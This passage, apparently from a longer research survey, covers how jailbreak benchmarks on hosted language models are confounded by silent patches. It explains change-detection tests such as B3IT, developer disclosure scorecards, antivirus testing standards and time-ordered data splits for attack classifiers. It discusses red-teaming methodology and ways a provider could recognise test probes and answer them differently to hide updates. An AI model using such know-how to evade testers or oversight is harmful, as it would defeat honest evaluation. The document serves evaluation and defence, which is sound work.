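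Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Even a real change might have been to the hardware rather than the model, since the method cannot distinguish between the two.

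The method also depends on companies choosing to return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. The 10 providers they monitored did not include Anthropic or Google, whose models appear in many jailbreak tests.

### A test that needs only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the likelier token, but when the two are this close, small fluctuations on the server determine which one appears, so repeating the prompt produces sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model will usually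 break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each 50 times as a reference. To check for a change later, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the new answers with the reference.

The simplest rule would be to report a change whenever a word appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If the model chooses equally between k words, the probability of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

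k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reference and new samples. With two words, 50 reference samples and three new ones, this comes to 25%. The reason is that three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. With ten new samples, the figure falls to 0.2%.

The miss rate is much lower. If a fraction p₁ of the old words and p₂ of the new ones belong to both sets, the test misses a change with probability at most p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂. When a tie between two words collapses to one of them, this bound is (1/2)^50, or practically zero. To deal with the false alarms in monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues averaged the differences over all five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

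| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| What the API must return | Log probabilities | Text only |
| Coverage | 23% of endpoints reached | Tied prompts found on 78% of 131 endpoints |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices | $0.14 | about $2.20 |
| Laboratory score (0.5 is guessing) | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Field trial | 189 endpoints, over four months | 53 endpoints, 23 days |
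| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Guard against false alarms in the field | High threshold | Change must last four days |

B3IT costs about 16 times as much as log-probability tracking, but still very little. The best earlier text-only method needed $67 a year to reach a score of 0.88. The laboratory scores come from different sets of models, so the small gap between 0.915 and 0.90 is little evidence that one method is better. Neither score measures a test's power at the very low false-alarm rate that hourly monitoring requires.

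One of B3IT's eight detections has good independent support, because the hosting company Together AI recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. B3IT fails when a model's reasoning is hidden, because the tester cannot see the first word the model generates. The search for tied prompts on 131 endpoints excluded any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the 78% figure may not hold for the most expensive models.

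### Why harmless prompts miss some patches

Both tests should detect a patch that changes the model's weights, if the change is large enough. They may also detect a new system prompt, because the model processes it together with the "x". But developers can also patch a jailbreak outside the model, and retraining a safety classifier is one of the fastest ways to do it.

If a developer retrains a classifier to block one attack family, the letter "x" still passes through it, and the same model answers with the same probabilities. Neither test would detect the change, however many samples the tester collected, even if the attack's success rate had fallen from 60% to zero. The tests would also miss a change that sends only suspicious requests to another model, because the "x" would never reach that model. A test that finds no change is therefore poor evidence that the developer hasn't patched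 an attack.

New hardware or an update unrelated to jailbreaks could set off an alarm, so an alarm is not good evidence of a patch either.

To detect a change in a classifier, the tester has to send prompts that it might block. Three kinds are useful together:

- old attacks that worked on the first date
- harmless near-misses, which resemble the attacks in form or topic but ask for nothing dangerous
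- harmless controls, such as ordinary questions about cooking or history

The combination of results helps to narrow down what happened.

| Old attacks | Near-misses | Controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail more often | Unchanged | Unchanged | A narrow block, such as a retrained classifier |
| Fail more often | Refused more often | Unchanged | A broad block that also stops harmless requests |
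| Fail more often | Changed | Changed | A new model, new weights or a new system prompt |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | New hardware, or an update unrelated to these attacks |

The third row does not rule out a deliberate patch, because a developer who trains a model against one attack may change its answers to everything else. The tester can learn more by using two types of near-misses. One puts a harmless request inside the old attack's cover story, and the other asks a harmless question about the dangerous topic directly. The filter is probably reacting to the technique if only the first type starts to fail, and to the topic if only the second does.

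The number of attacks needed to detect a change depends mostly on how often they used to succeed. Assuming that attempts are independent, an attack that succeeded half the time would fail ten times in a row on an unchanged model with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If it succeeded 5% of the time, ten failures in a row would be more likely than not, and the tester would need about 135 consecutive failures to be equally sure that the model had changed.

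### How probes reveal the attacks

The developer can see every test prompt, so sending an unpublished variant of an attack reveals it. If the developer then trains a classifier on that variant, the test will have caused the drop in attack success that it was meant to detect. Repeating the attack often makes this more likely, so a tester can safely send harmless prompts every hour but has to send attacks sparingly.

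A company could also recognise the probes and treat them differently. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider a host that secretly serves a cheaper version of an open-weight model. If the host notices unusual test prompts, it can send just those to the genuine model. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues use prompts that look like ordinary user requests and send each one only once. They then compare each response with many from their own copy of the genuine model.

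This solution helps little with jailbreaks on closed models. The tester has no copy of the model to compare against, and an attack cannot look entirely like an ordinary request, since classifiers are built to tell the two apart. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks are easier to disguise, so they may be better for frequent checks, but they will not detect a block so narrow that it doesn't affect them.

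A provider could also easily recognise an hourly "x" and answer it with stored log probabilities to hide an update. Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Providers can make the method harder to use without targeting the people who use it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests.

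### What developers disclose

Outsiders would have less need for such tests if developers published what they changed and when. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines to what extent they do. It defines a silent update as any change to a system already in service that materially affects what users get from it and that the company has not made public. A new safety classifier can therefore be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. A change counts as disclosed only if it is linked to a named version and a date. Silent updates are a broader category than silent patches because they need not block an attack.

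One scorecard covers nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Developers can earn up to 37 points for practices such as documenting versions and giving notice before retiring a model. The average score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
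| Document names that users can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publish which version each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Mention safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Name a fixed, callable version in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders match an API response to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

The last two rows matter most for jailbreak testing. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 lists results under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API uses names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A tester who gets a different ASR from the one in the report cannot tell whether the two tests used the same model.

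Anthropic is the one developer that names a fixed version, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released snapshot, but some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders have to trust the developer even when the name is precise, because the API returns whatever model name the company chooses and users can't verify the weights, system prompt or classifiers behind it.

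The company hosting a model can matter as much as its version. Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. The same attack could therefore have different success rates on the two services, even if the model name is the same.

Terms of service may also discourage outside tests. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms name it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict using their services for competing products, and could interpret that to include benchmarking. The risk is probably greatest for researchers at rival companies. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith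 tests in the public interest.

One person did all the scoring for the scorecard. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the developers independently. Both relied only on public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means that they found no public evidence of a practice, and the company may still follow it internally. The scorecard shows that developers could make silent updates without outsiders being able to tell, but not how often they do.

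The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version of a model by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so users can check later whether they are getting the same version. For patches outside the model, Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers record every change to a classifier, system prompt or routing rule and disclose it within a fixed period. A tester could then compare the date of a fall in the ASR with the dates of these changes, without sending any more attacks.

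## How antivirus testers handle products that update during the test

Antivirus testers had this problem long before anyone tested jailbreaks. Antivirus products recognise a lot of malware from lists of known threats, which vendors update daily or hourly. Once a vendor has seen a sample (one piece of malware), it can add detection for it. A later test on the same sample may only show that the vendor has seen it, just as a low ASR on a published jailbreak may only show that the developer has read the paper describing it.

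After a September test, probably in 2015, the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives sent vendors the malicious files that their products had missed. The lab's *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that 100 days later, many products detected every file in the test. Six vendors had added detection for only about 90% of the files they had missed, which still raised their detection rates to between 99.2% and 99.9%. A vendor outside the test series, which had not received the files, had also added detection for about 90% of those it had missed. That is only one vendor, but it suggests that scores on an old test set rise a lot even if the tester tells nobody what was in it.

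Antivirus testers developed two designs for testing products that update. In a retrospective test, they freeze the product and give it malware that appeared afterwards. In a live test, they let every product update and expose all of the products to current threats at the same time.

### Freezing the product

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) describes a test of 12 products:

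1. The lab froze each product with the updates it had on 3 March 2015.
2. It collected 1,463 samples of widespread malware that first appeared shortly after that date.
3. It scanned the samples with the frozen products, which had no connection to their vendors' servers.
4. It ran any sample that the scan had missed, to see whether the product would stop the malware once it started behaving suspiciously. A product that warned about only some of the damage got no credit.
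5. If a product left the decision to the user, the lab gave it half credit.
6. It compared the results with the number of harmless files that each product had wrongly flagged in an earlier test.

Five of the results show how much the products differed:

| Vendor | Blocked | Left to the user | Missed | Score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,448 | 0 | 15 | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,253 | 0 | 210 | 86% | 1 |
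| Emsisoft | 777 | 667 | 19 | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 985 | 0 | 478 | 67% | 77 |
| ThreatTrack | 682 | 0 | 781 | 47% | 50 |

These samples first appeared after the freeze, so no vendor could have added detection for them beforehand. The scores therefore show how well each product's general methods worked on new malware, but they also depend on the scoring rules. Emsisoft would have scored 53% if users had always made the wrong choice and 99% if they had always made the right one.

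Scores from different years are hard to compare because the malware is different each time. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), Microsoft scored 75% and eScan 85%. A year later Microsoft scored 53% and eScan 93%. The products may have changed, or the new samples may have suited one better than the other.

The magazine Virus Bulletin used a version of this design that also covered the weeks before the freeze. Its *11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification* (2009) describes four sets of malware samples, grouped by the week they were first seen. Three sets came from the three weeks before vendors submitted their products, and the fourth came from the week after. If a product detected 90% of the older samples and 60% of the newest, much of its score probably came from the vendor having already seen the malware. Researchers who train malware classifiers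 split their data by date for similar reasons.

### Testing all products at once

A retrospective test leaves out the updates that most users get. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a live test that includes them:

1. The lab searches the web for malicious sites. It tries each candidate on a clean computer without antivirus software, to make sure that the attack works.
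2. Each product runs on its own computer, with full access to the internet and its vendor's servers. The lab updates the products before every test case.
3. A program opens the same malicious address on all the computers simultaneously.
4. If nothing blocks the malware, the lab lets it run for several minutes, in case the product reacts late.
5. The lab's own software records changes to files, settings and network traffic, so the lab does not have to trust the product's report.
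6. The lab resets every computer before the next case.

The products can block an attack at any stage. In AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024), 16 products faced 471 cases and scored between 93.7% and 99.8%. The four best products missed one case each, and the next four missed two each. AV-Comparatives does not treat small differences as meaningful and groups products with similar scores into clusters. It also lowers the awards of products with many false alarms. F-Secure shared the highest protection score but blocked 45 harmless sites and files, while Kaspersky blocked one.

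Six vendors had products in both the 2015 retrospective test and the 2024 live test.

| Vendor | Frozen, 2015 | Live, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99% | 99.6% |
| F-Secure | 93% | 99.8% |
| Kaspersky | 92% | 98.7% |
| ESET | 86% | 99.2% |
| Avast | 67% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 98.3% |

Updates account for only part of the difference between the columns, because the tests were nine years apart and used different malware, and the live test also let products block malicious websites. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if fast updates can make up for weaker general detection. The live score is more useful to a customer who is always online, while the frozen score is more useful to someone who wants to know how a product handles new malware before its vendor has responded.

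Live testing is still standard. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products, seven of which won the highest award. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* reports that the best products in AV-Comparatives' business test from the same period stopped 99.8% of 400 live cases.

### How cloud detection broke the frozen design

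Freezing works if the whole product is on the tester's computer, but by 2009 vendors were moving more of their detection to their own servers, or "the cloud". A cloud-based product can send a query about a suspicious file to its vendor's server, which responds using the vendor's latest information. Blocking updates on the tester's computer does not freeze such a product, because the vendor can change the server's response at any time.

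AV-Comparatives disconnected products from the cloud in its retrospective test because the test took months, and the lab expected vendors to blacklist most of the samples in that time. Critics objected that this left out part of the product. AV-Comparatives called the objection a "marketing excuse", arguing that cloud services mostly look up known malware and so can rarely judge a completely new file. As evidence, it reported that some cloud-dependent products had taken weeks to detect all the samples, even with the cloud switched on. It also pointed out that many companies disable the cloud connection.

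This shows that the cloud did not catch everything immediately, but not how many samples it would have caught on their first day, which is what the critics would want to know. AV-Comparatives had a good reason to exclude the cloud from a test of general detection, but the result was weak evidence of how well the products protected customers who used it.

Frozen tests eventually fell out of use at both organisations. The most recent one listed in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015. Virus Bulletin's version measured how well products kept up after losing internet access. Its *VB100 methodology* announced the end of that test because it had become less relevant.

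### AMTSO's remedies

Testers and vendors develop shared rules through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016), first adopted in 2009, concludes that products using remote resources "cannot be 'frozen'". Testers can therefore no longer run products one after another, or repeat a test later, under identical conditions. Tests of hosted language models have the same limits.

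AMTSO's main remedy is to expose all products to a threat as close to simultaneously as possible. If a tester runs them one after another, the vendors of the later ones have more time to discover the threat and add protection. Even if all products start at the same time, a slow one may still be scanning a large batch of files when its vendor adds detection for the last few. AMTSO therefore prefers small batches, or ideally a separate test for each sample.

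Samples should also be as fresh as possible. Checking that a sample really is malicious takes time, and vendors may find it in the meantime. AMTSO suggests testing all available samples immediately, checking them afterwards and counting only the valid ones. AV-Comparatives checks its cases before the live test, which avoids wasted runs but gives vendors slightly longer to react.

Nobody can repeat the test exactly, so good records matter more. AMTSO recommends logging the traffic between each product and its vendor, and recording when and where the test took place. If the version keeps changing, testers can report it at the start and end of the test. Vendors may also share their server logs, under a non-disclosure agreement if necessary. These logs could show what the server replied during the test, which the tester could not reconstruct later.

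A single live test is weak evidence even with good records. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), first adopted in 2008, suggests repeating tests with new samples, for example by testing fresh malware every day for a month and comparing the daily detection rates. The guidance on cloud products also allows testers to compare products that faced different threats, if the test cases were similar in type and severity and there were enough of them over a long enough period. This is useful for jailbreak testing, where many attacks generate different prompts for each target.

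### Rules for testers and vendors

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets rules for testers and vendors. A vendor whose product is in a test can choose to become a "participant", which requires it to make certain disclosures and gives it the right to check how the tester configured its product and to comment on the results.

| Topic | Testers | Vendors |
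|---|---|---|
| Notice | Must give notice of the test plan between two months and five business days before the start | May ask to be left out, but the tester can refuse |
| Disclosure | Must publish the method, dates, funding and conflicts of interest | Participants must report features that interfere with testing, and unusual differences between the tested product and the one customers get |
| Conduct | Must treat all products equally | Must not change a product specifically to affect the test |
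| Disputes | Must say in the plan whether vendors can dispute results, and keep evidence | May have to support a dispute with proof |
| Comment | May reply once to each comment | Participants may publish comments on AMTSO's website |

The disclosure rule targets "golden samples", versions of a product that a vendor makes to do well in a test and does not give to ordinary customers. If the tester knows that a product was exposed to the test samples beforehand, the tester should report that too. Giving only some vendors an early look at the test samples counts as unfair.

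The ban on changing a product during a test is of limited use against patching. Whether a change breaks the ban depends on the vendor's intention, and general improvements and routine updates are allowed. A language model developer who blocked a benchmark's prompts during a test could truthfully say that the block also protected users. Testing all models at once would work better because developers would have less time to patch.

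Under another rule, if a product's detection rate falls from 90% to 0% in a month, the tester has to contact the vendor and try to find the cause before calling the product defective. A jailbreak tester who saw an ASR fall that far could easily do the same, by asking the developer whether it had patched the attack, suspended the test account or changed the API.

Testers have started to use this protocol for AI security products. According to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), SecureIQLab gave notice of such a test on 23 March 2026, began it on 4 April and published it on 20 July.

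### Do vendors have too much influence?

An obvious objection to AMTSO's protocol is that vendors helped write the rules for testing their own products. The protocol lists 15 people in the working group behind the 2019 version, of whom ten worked for security vendors and two for testing labs. AMTSO says that taking part did not mean endorsing the result.

Vendors also influence individual tests. AV-Comparatives let them choose each year whether to enter its retrospective test, so a vendor that expected a poor score could stay out, and the test ran only if enough vendors agreed to take part. After each month of the live test, AV-Comparatives lets vendors dispute the cases in which their product failed. Vendors have no reason to dispute successes wrongly credited to their products, so corrections will tend to raise scores. AMTSO allows testers to charge for disputes or offer them only to some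 vendors, but the test report must disclose such limits.

But the protocol also protects testers. They can test a product against its vendor's wishes, they do not have to reveal the samples in advance, and AMTSO promises to defend their right to test. Vendors can also spot real mistakes, such as a badly configured product. The objection is therefore strongest for disputes and optional tests, and weaker for advance notice, which gives vendors a date but not the samples. A lab could correct much of the bias in disputes by having someone independent recheck a random selection of the successes as well.

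A similar standard for jailbreak tests would carry the same risk, especially as developers already grade jailbreak reports themselves.

### What carries over to language models

Most of these practices have a counterpart for hosted language models, but few carry over completely.

| Antivirus practice | Counterpart for language models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the product | Download the weights, or use a snapshot | A snapshot does not freeze the classifiers or routing |
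| Use malware that appeared after the freeze | Use attack families that appeared after the model's release | A reworded old attack can look new |
| Expose all products at once | Send each prompt to all targets at about the same time | The prompt may suit one target better |
| Try the sample on an unprotected computer | Try the prompt with the safeguards switched off | Usually only the developer can do this |
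| Check samples after the test | Save all responses and have people label them later | A failure may mean a weak prompt or a strong safeguard |
| Record versions and times | Save the model name, time, account, full response and any errors | The name does not identify the classifiers |
| Forbid golden samples | Use ordinary accounts, and ask the developer to confirm that they get the public service | Outsiders cannot verify the answer |
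| Send missed samples to vendors | Report successful attacks after the test | The developer can then patch them, so they no longer work as unseen attacks |

The analogy is weakest on what makes a sample valid. A file that steals passwords is malicious whether or not an antivirus product recognises it. A tester can usually confirm this by running the file on an unprotected computer, although some malware needs a particular server to work or hides its behaviour on a virtual machine.

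A prompt, by contrast, is a jailbreak only for the models it works on. The attacks that Mitra built for Gemma 3, for instance, rarely worked on Gemma 4. Sending them to both models at the same moment would have met AMTSO's standard for simultaneous exposure, but the comparison would still have been unfair to Gemma 3. It would be fairer to put the same effort into attacking each model and let the prompts differ, which is closer to AMTSO's idea of comparing products on different but similar threats.

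Randomness is also a bigger problem for jailbreak tests than for antivirus tests. Antivirus results can vary too, but a product that recognises a file will normally recognise it again until something changes, whereas a language model may refuse a prompt and then comply with it a minute later. Suppose a tester tries 471 prompts once each on two identical models that have a 30% chance of complying with any given prompt. In about one test in 20, the models' ASRs would differ by chance by more than six points, which is roughly the whole range of scores in the 2024 antivirus test.

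Rewording a prompt takes much less work than rewriting most malware. Malware authors do vary their files, and some viruses change form every time they copy themselves, but the new version still has to run. A language model can reword a jailbreak in seconds, so a benchmark with 1,000 prompts may contain only a handful of techniques.

Antivirus testers face a smaller version of this problem. AMTSO warns that 50 variants of one malware family do not make a diverse test, and in 2014 AV-Comparatives reduced its test set to one sample per variant. Jailbreak testers could similarly count attack families as well as prompts. They should also date each attack from the first appearance of its family, because a new prompt may use a technique developers have known about for years.

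Antivirus testers can search for malicious websites, which lets them test products on malware that is actually spreading. Jailbreak testers can look at public forums, but only the developer can see what attackers send to a hosted model. So even if all the public jailbreaks in a test are new, they may differ a lot from the attacks the model receives in use.

### AMTSO's guidelines for AI agents

AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing "agentic security products" on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents*. These products protect AI agents, which are systems in which a model can use tools and take actions. For example, a product might stop an agent from sending private data to an attacker. AMTSO had circulated a draft in June and invited comments from members and non-members until 20 July (AMTSO, 2026).

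The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) deals with a problem closely related to patching during a jailbreak benchmark, in which the model behind an agent may change while a tester is evaluating the security product around it. The draft excludes the model's own resistance to jailbreaks, so it is not a standard for jailbreak benchmarks.

The draft's most useful addition is to test the attacks without the security product both before and after the main test. In an invented example, 90 out of 100 attacks succeed without the product before the main test, and four succeed with it, so the product seems to have stopped at least 86. When the tester removes the product afterwards, only 40 succeed. The model's developer may have patched many of the attacks during the test, so the product may deserve much less credit. The draft calls an attack "inactive"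 if it can no longer cause harm, and lists model updates as one possible cause. Testers should report such changes.

Jailbreak researchers can use the same method to test a defence they add to a hosted model. A second test without the defence would show whether the model changed during the experiment. The method does not work for safeguards built into the model, because outsiders cannot switch those off.

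The draft also separates two kinds of defensive success that a single ASR combines. If the model refuses a harmful instruction on its own, the tester records a "model refusal" and gives the security product no credit. Jailbreak tests could also report model refusals separately from classifier blocks, where the API makes the difference visible. Readers could then tell whether a fall in the ASR came from new classifier blocks or from the model refusing more often.

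When results vary between runs, the draft asks testers to repeat the attack and report all the outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. It also includes an "inconclusive" category for cases where the tester cannot tell what happened. How a tester counts these cases can change a jailbreak score considerably. For example, Claude Fable 5's attack success rate under TAP nearly doubled when Franco left out the attempts that got no reply.

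## Splitting attacks by date: lessons from malware detection

Researchers who train their own malware detectors can copy the antivirus labs' retrospective tests by training on older samples and testing on newer ones. For years, many of them split their samples at random instead and reported scores that their detectors would not have reached in real use. Jailbreak researchers can easily make the same mistake when they train classifiers on attacks collected over many months.

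### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers often test a classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the labelled examples at random into ten parts, train the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The average score is a good guide to future performance if future examples resemble past ones.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and new families keep appearing. Suppose a family with 50 variants first appears in November. A random 90/10 split puts about 45 of them in the training data, so the classifier easily recognises the other five. A classifier trained in October and used in November would have seen no examples of the family. The random split gives too high a score because it lets the classifier train on malware that didn't exist in October.

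Jailbreaks also come in families. Anyone can combine one role-play template with thousands of harmful requests, and a random split will put copies of the same template on both sides.

Later information can leak into an evaluation through other choices too. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies systems that look for attacks in records of computer activity, also avoids using test-period data to choose the model version or set the alarm threshold. It deliberately leaves in the training data some malicious activity that people recognised as malicious only later, because removing it would have required knowledge that nobody had at the time.

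### Three rules for an honest split

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much these leaks had inflated results for Android malware. Published F1 scores for this task went as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They proposed three rules for splitting the data:

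1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
2. In each test period, the harmless and the malicious apps must come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by spotting functions that Android added recently.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. Researchers may choose a different share for the training set.

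They applied the rules to 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. They trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016.

They tested three classifiers. DREBIN looks for features in an app's code and draws a straight boundary between harmless and malicious apps. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. The third is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. For the first two, Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of splitting the data, with 10% malware throughout:

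| Split | DREBIN (F1) | MaMaDroid (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third rule matters because an unrealistic share of malware can hide the effect of time. When 90% of the apps in both sets were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with a random split and 0.96 with the correct time order, so its performance seemed to barely decline over time. But a detector that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test set (precision 0.9, recall 1), compared with 0.18 on a test set with 10% malware.

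### Area under time

A single F1 score for two years does not show whether a detector lasted. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore divided the test period into months, calculated the score for each month separately, and summarised the results in a measure called area under time (AUT):

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1,

where N is the number of months and f(k) is the score in month k. Each term is the average of two neighbouring months, so AUT is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score can be F1, recall or any other measure on that scale.

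Here are two invented detectors over four months:

| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

For detector A, the three averages are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.70. Detector B has the same scores in reverse order, so it gets the same AUT. But A is getting worse while B is improving, as a hosted service might if its developer kept patching it. Anyone choosing a detector for month 5 would probably want B, so papers should report the monthly scores next to the AUT.

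On the real data, AUT over 24 months was 0.64 for the neural network, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Of the best scores reported in the original papers, MaMaDroid's was the highest, and DREBIN and the neural network scored about the same in cross-validation on the new data. MaMaDroid failed mainly by missing malware, with an AUT of 0.77 for precision but only 0.20 for recall.

These figures are for detectors that nobody updated. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN every month on the 1% of new apps it classified with the least confidence, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71. That took 709 labels over two years. Retraining on every new app raised the AUT to 0.82 but took 71,988 labels. A developer who labels a few well-chosen attacks may therefore get more than half the benefit of labelling them all, if jailbreaks change in the way that Android malware does.

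### What five years of data changed

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid because it performed poorly. They also added shorter observation windows, so researchers can calculate AUT for each year or quarter as well as for the whole test.

| AUT for F1 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
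|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The neural network had looked more durable in the first study, but over four years the two were practically equal, with the neural network ahead only in 2016.

A bad split can also make a detector look worse. In the longer data, DREBIN's F1 was 0.30 when the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, compared with 0.47 under all three rules. In the earlier study, the same mismatch had raised the score.

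Other kinds of malware changed more slowly. A detector for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, though the test lasted only ten weeks, and one for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. The size of the Android decline is therefore weak evidence of how fast a jailbreak detector's performance will fall.

### Where the three rules fall short

Two data sets can follow all three rules and still give different results. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five detectors on two such sets covering the same years, and all five scored higher on the same one. They found several causes, two of which matter most for jailbreaks.

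The first is what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. On one data set, the detector MalScan had an AUT of 0.83 when they trained it on data from 2017 and tested it on data from 2018, slightly better than DREBIN's 0.80. In the three earlier pairs of years, MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.53 and DREBIN between 0.63 and 0.75. A researcher using only the last pair would have picked the wrong detector. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over several pairs of years and reporting the mean and standard deviation, which were 0.72 ± 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan.

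The other cause is the source of the samples. Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other app stores. It scored 0.90 on test apps from the same sources. When they swapped the sources, so that the malicious apps came from Google Play, it scored 0.08. DREBIN had mostly learned to recognise the store. Collections of jailbreaks can lead to the same error. Of the prompt sets that Fomin used, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising which set they came from.

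A split by date can also put the same attack families in both the training and test sets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network attacks, trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each attack family and tested them on the rest. Two detectors caught 99.5% and 99.8% of the later attacks. When the researchers left whole families out of the training data, the same two detectors caught an average of only 70% and 37% of the attacks in those families. Both tests kept the time order, but only the second measured how well the detectors would catch a new kind of attack.

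### Ten months of jailbreaks

The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025). Its data set contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations that the Rapid Response experiments also used. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online communities such as Reddit and Discord, and Piet and colleagues checked these by hand.

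Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 jailbreaks using data from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site and used the votes to estimate how popular each template was on each day. They drew ten templates a day, assuming two equally common kinds of attacker. Novices choose a template in proportion to its total votes, while experienced users choose one in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. They gave each prompt a different harmful request.

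Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month, using human-checked labels, and ran it unchanged on the other nine. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels:

1. The current detector labels all of the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.
2. The researchers add these prompts to the training data and treat the labels as correct.
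3. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it for the following week.

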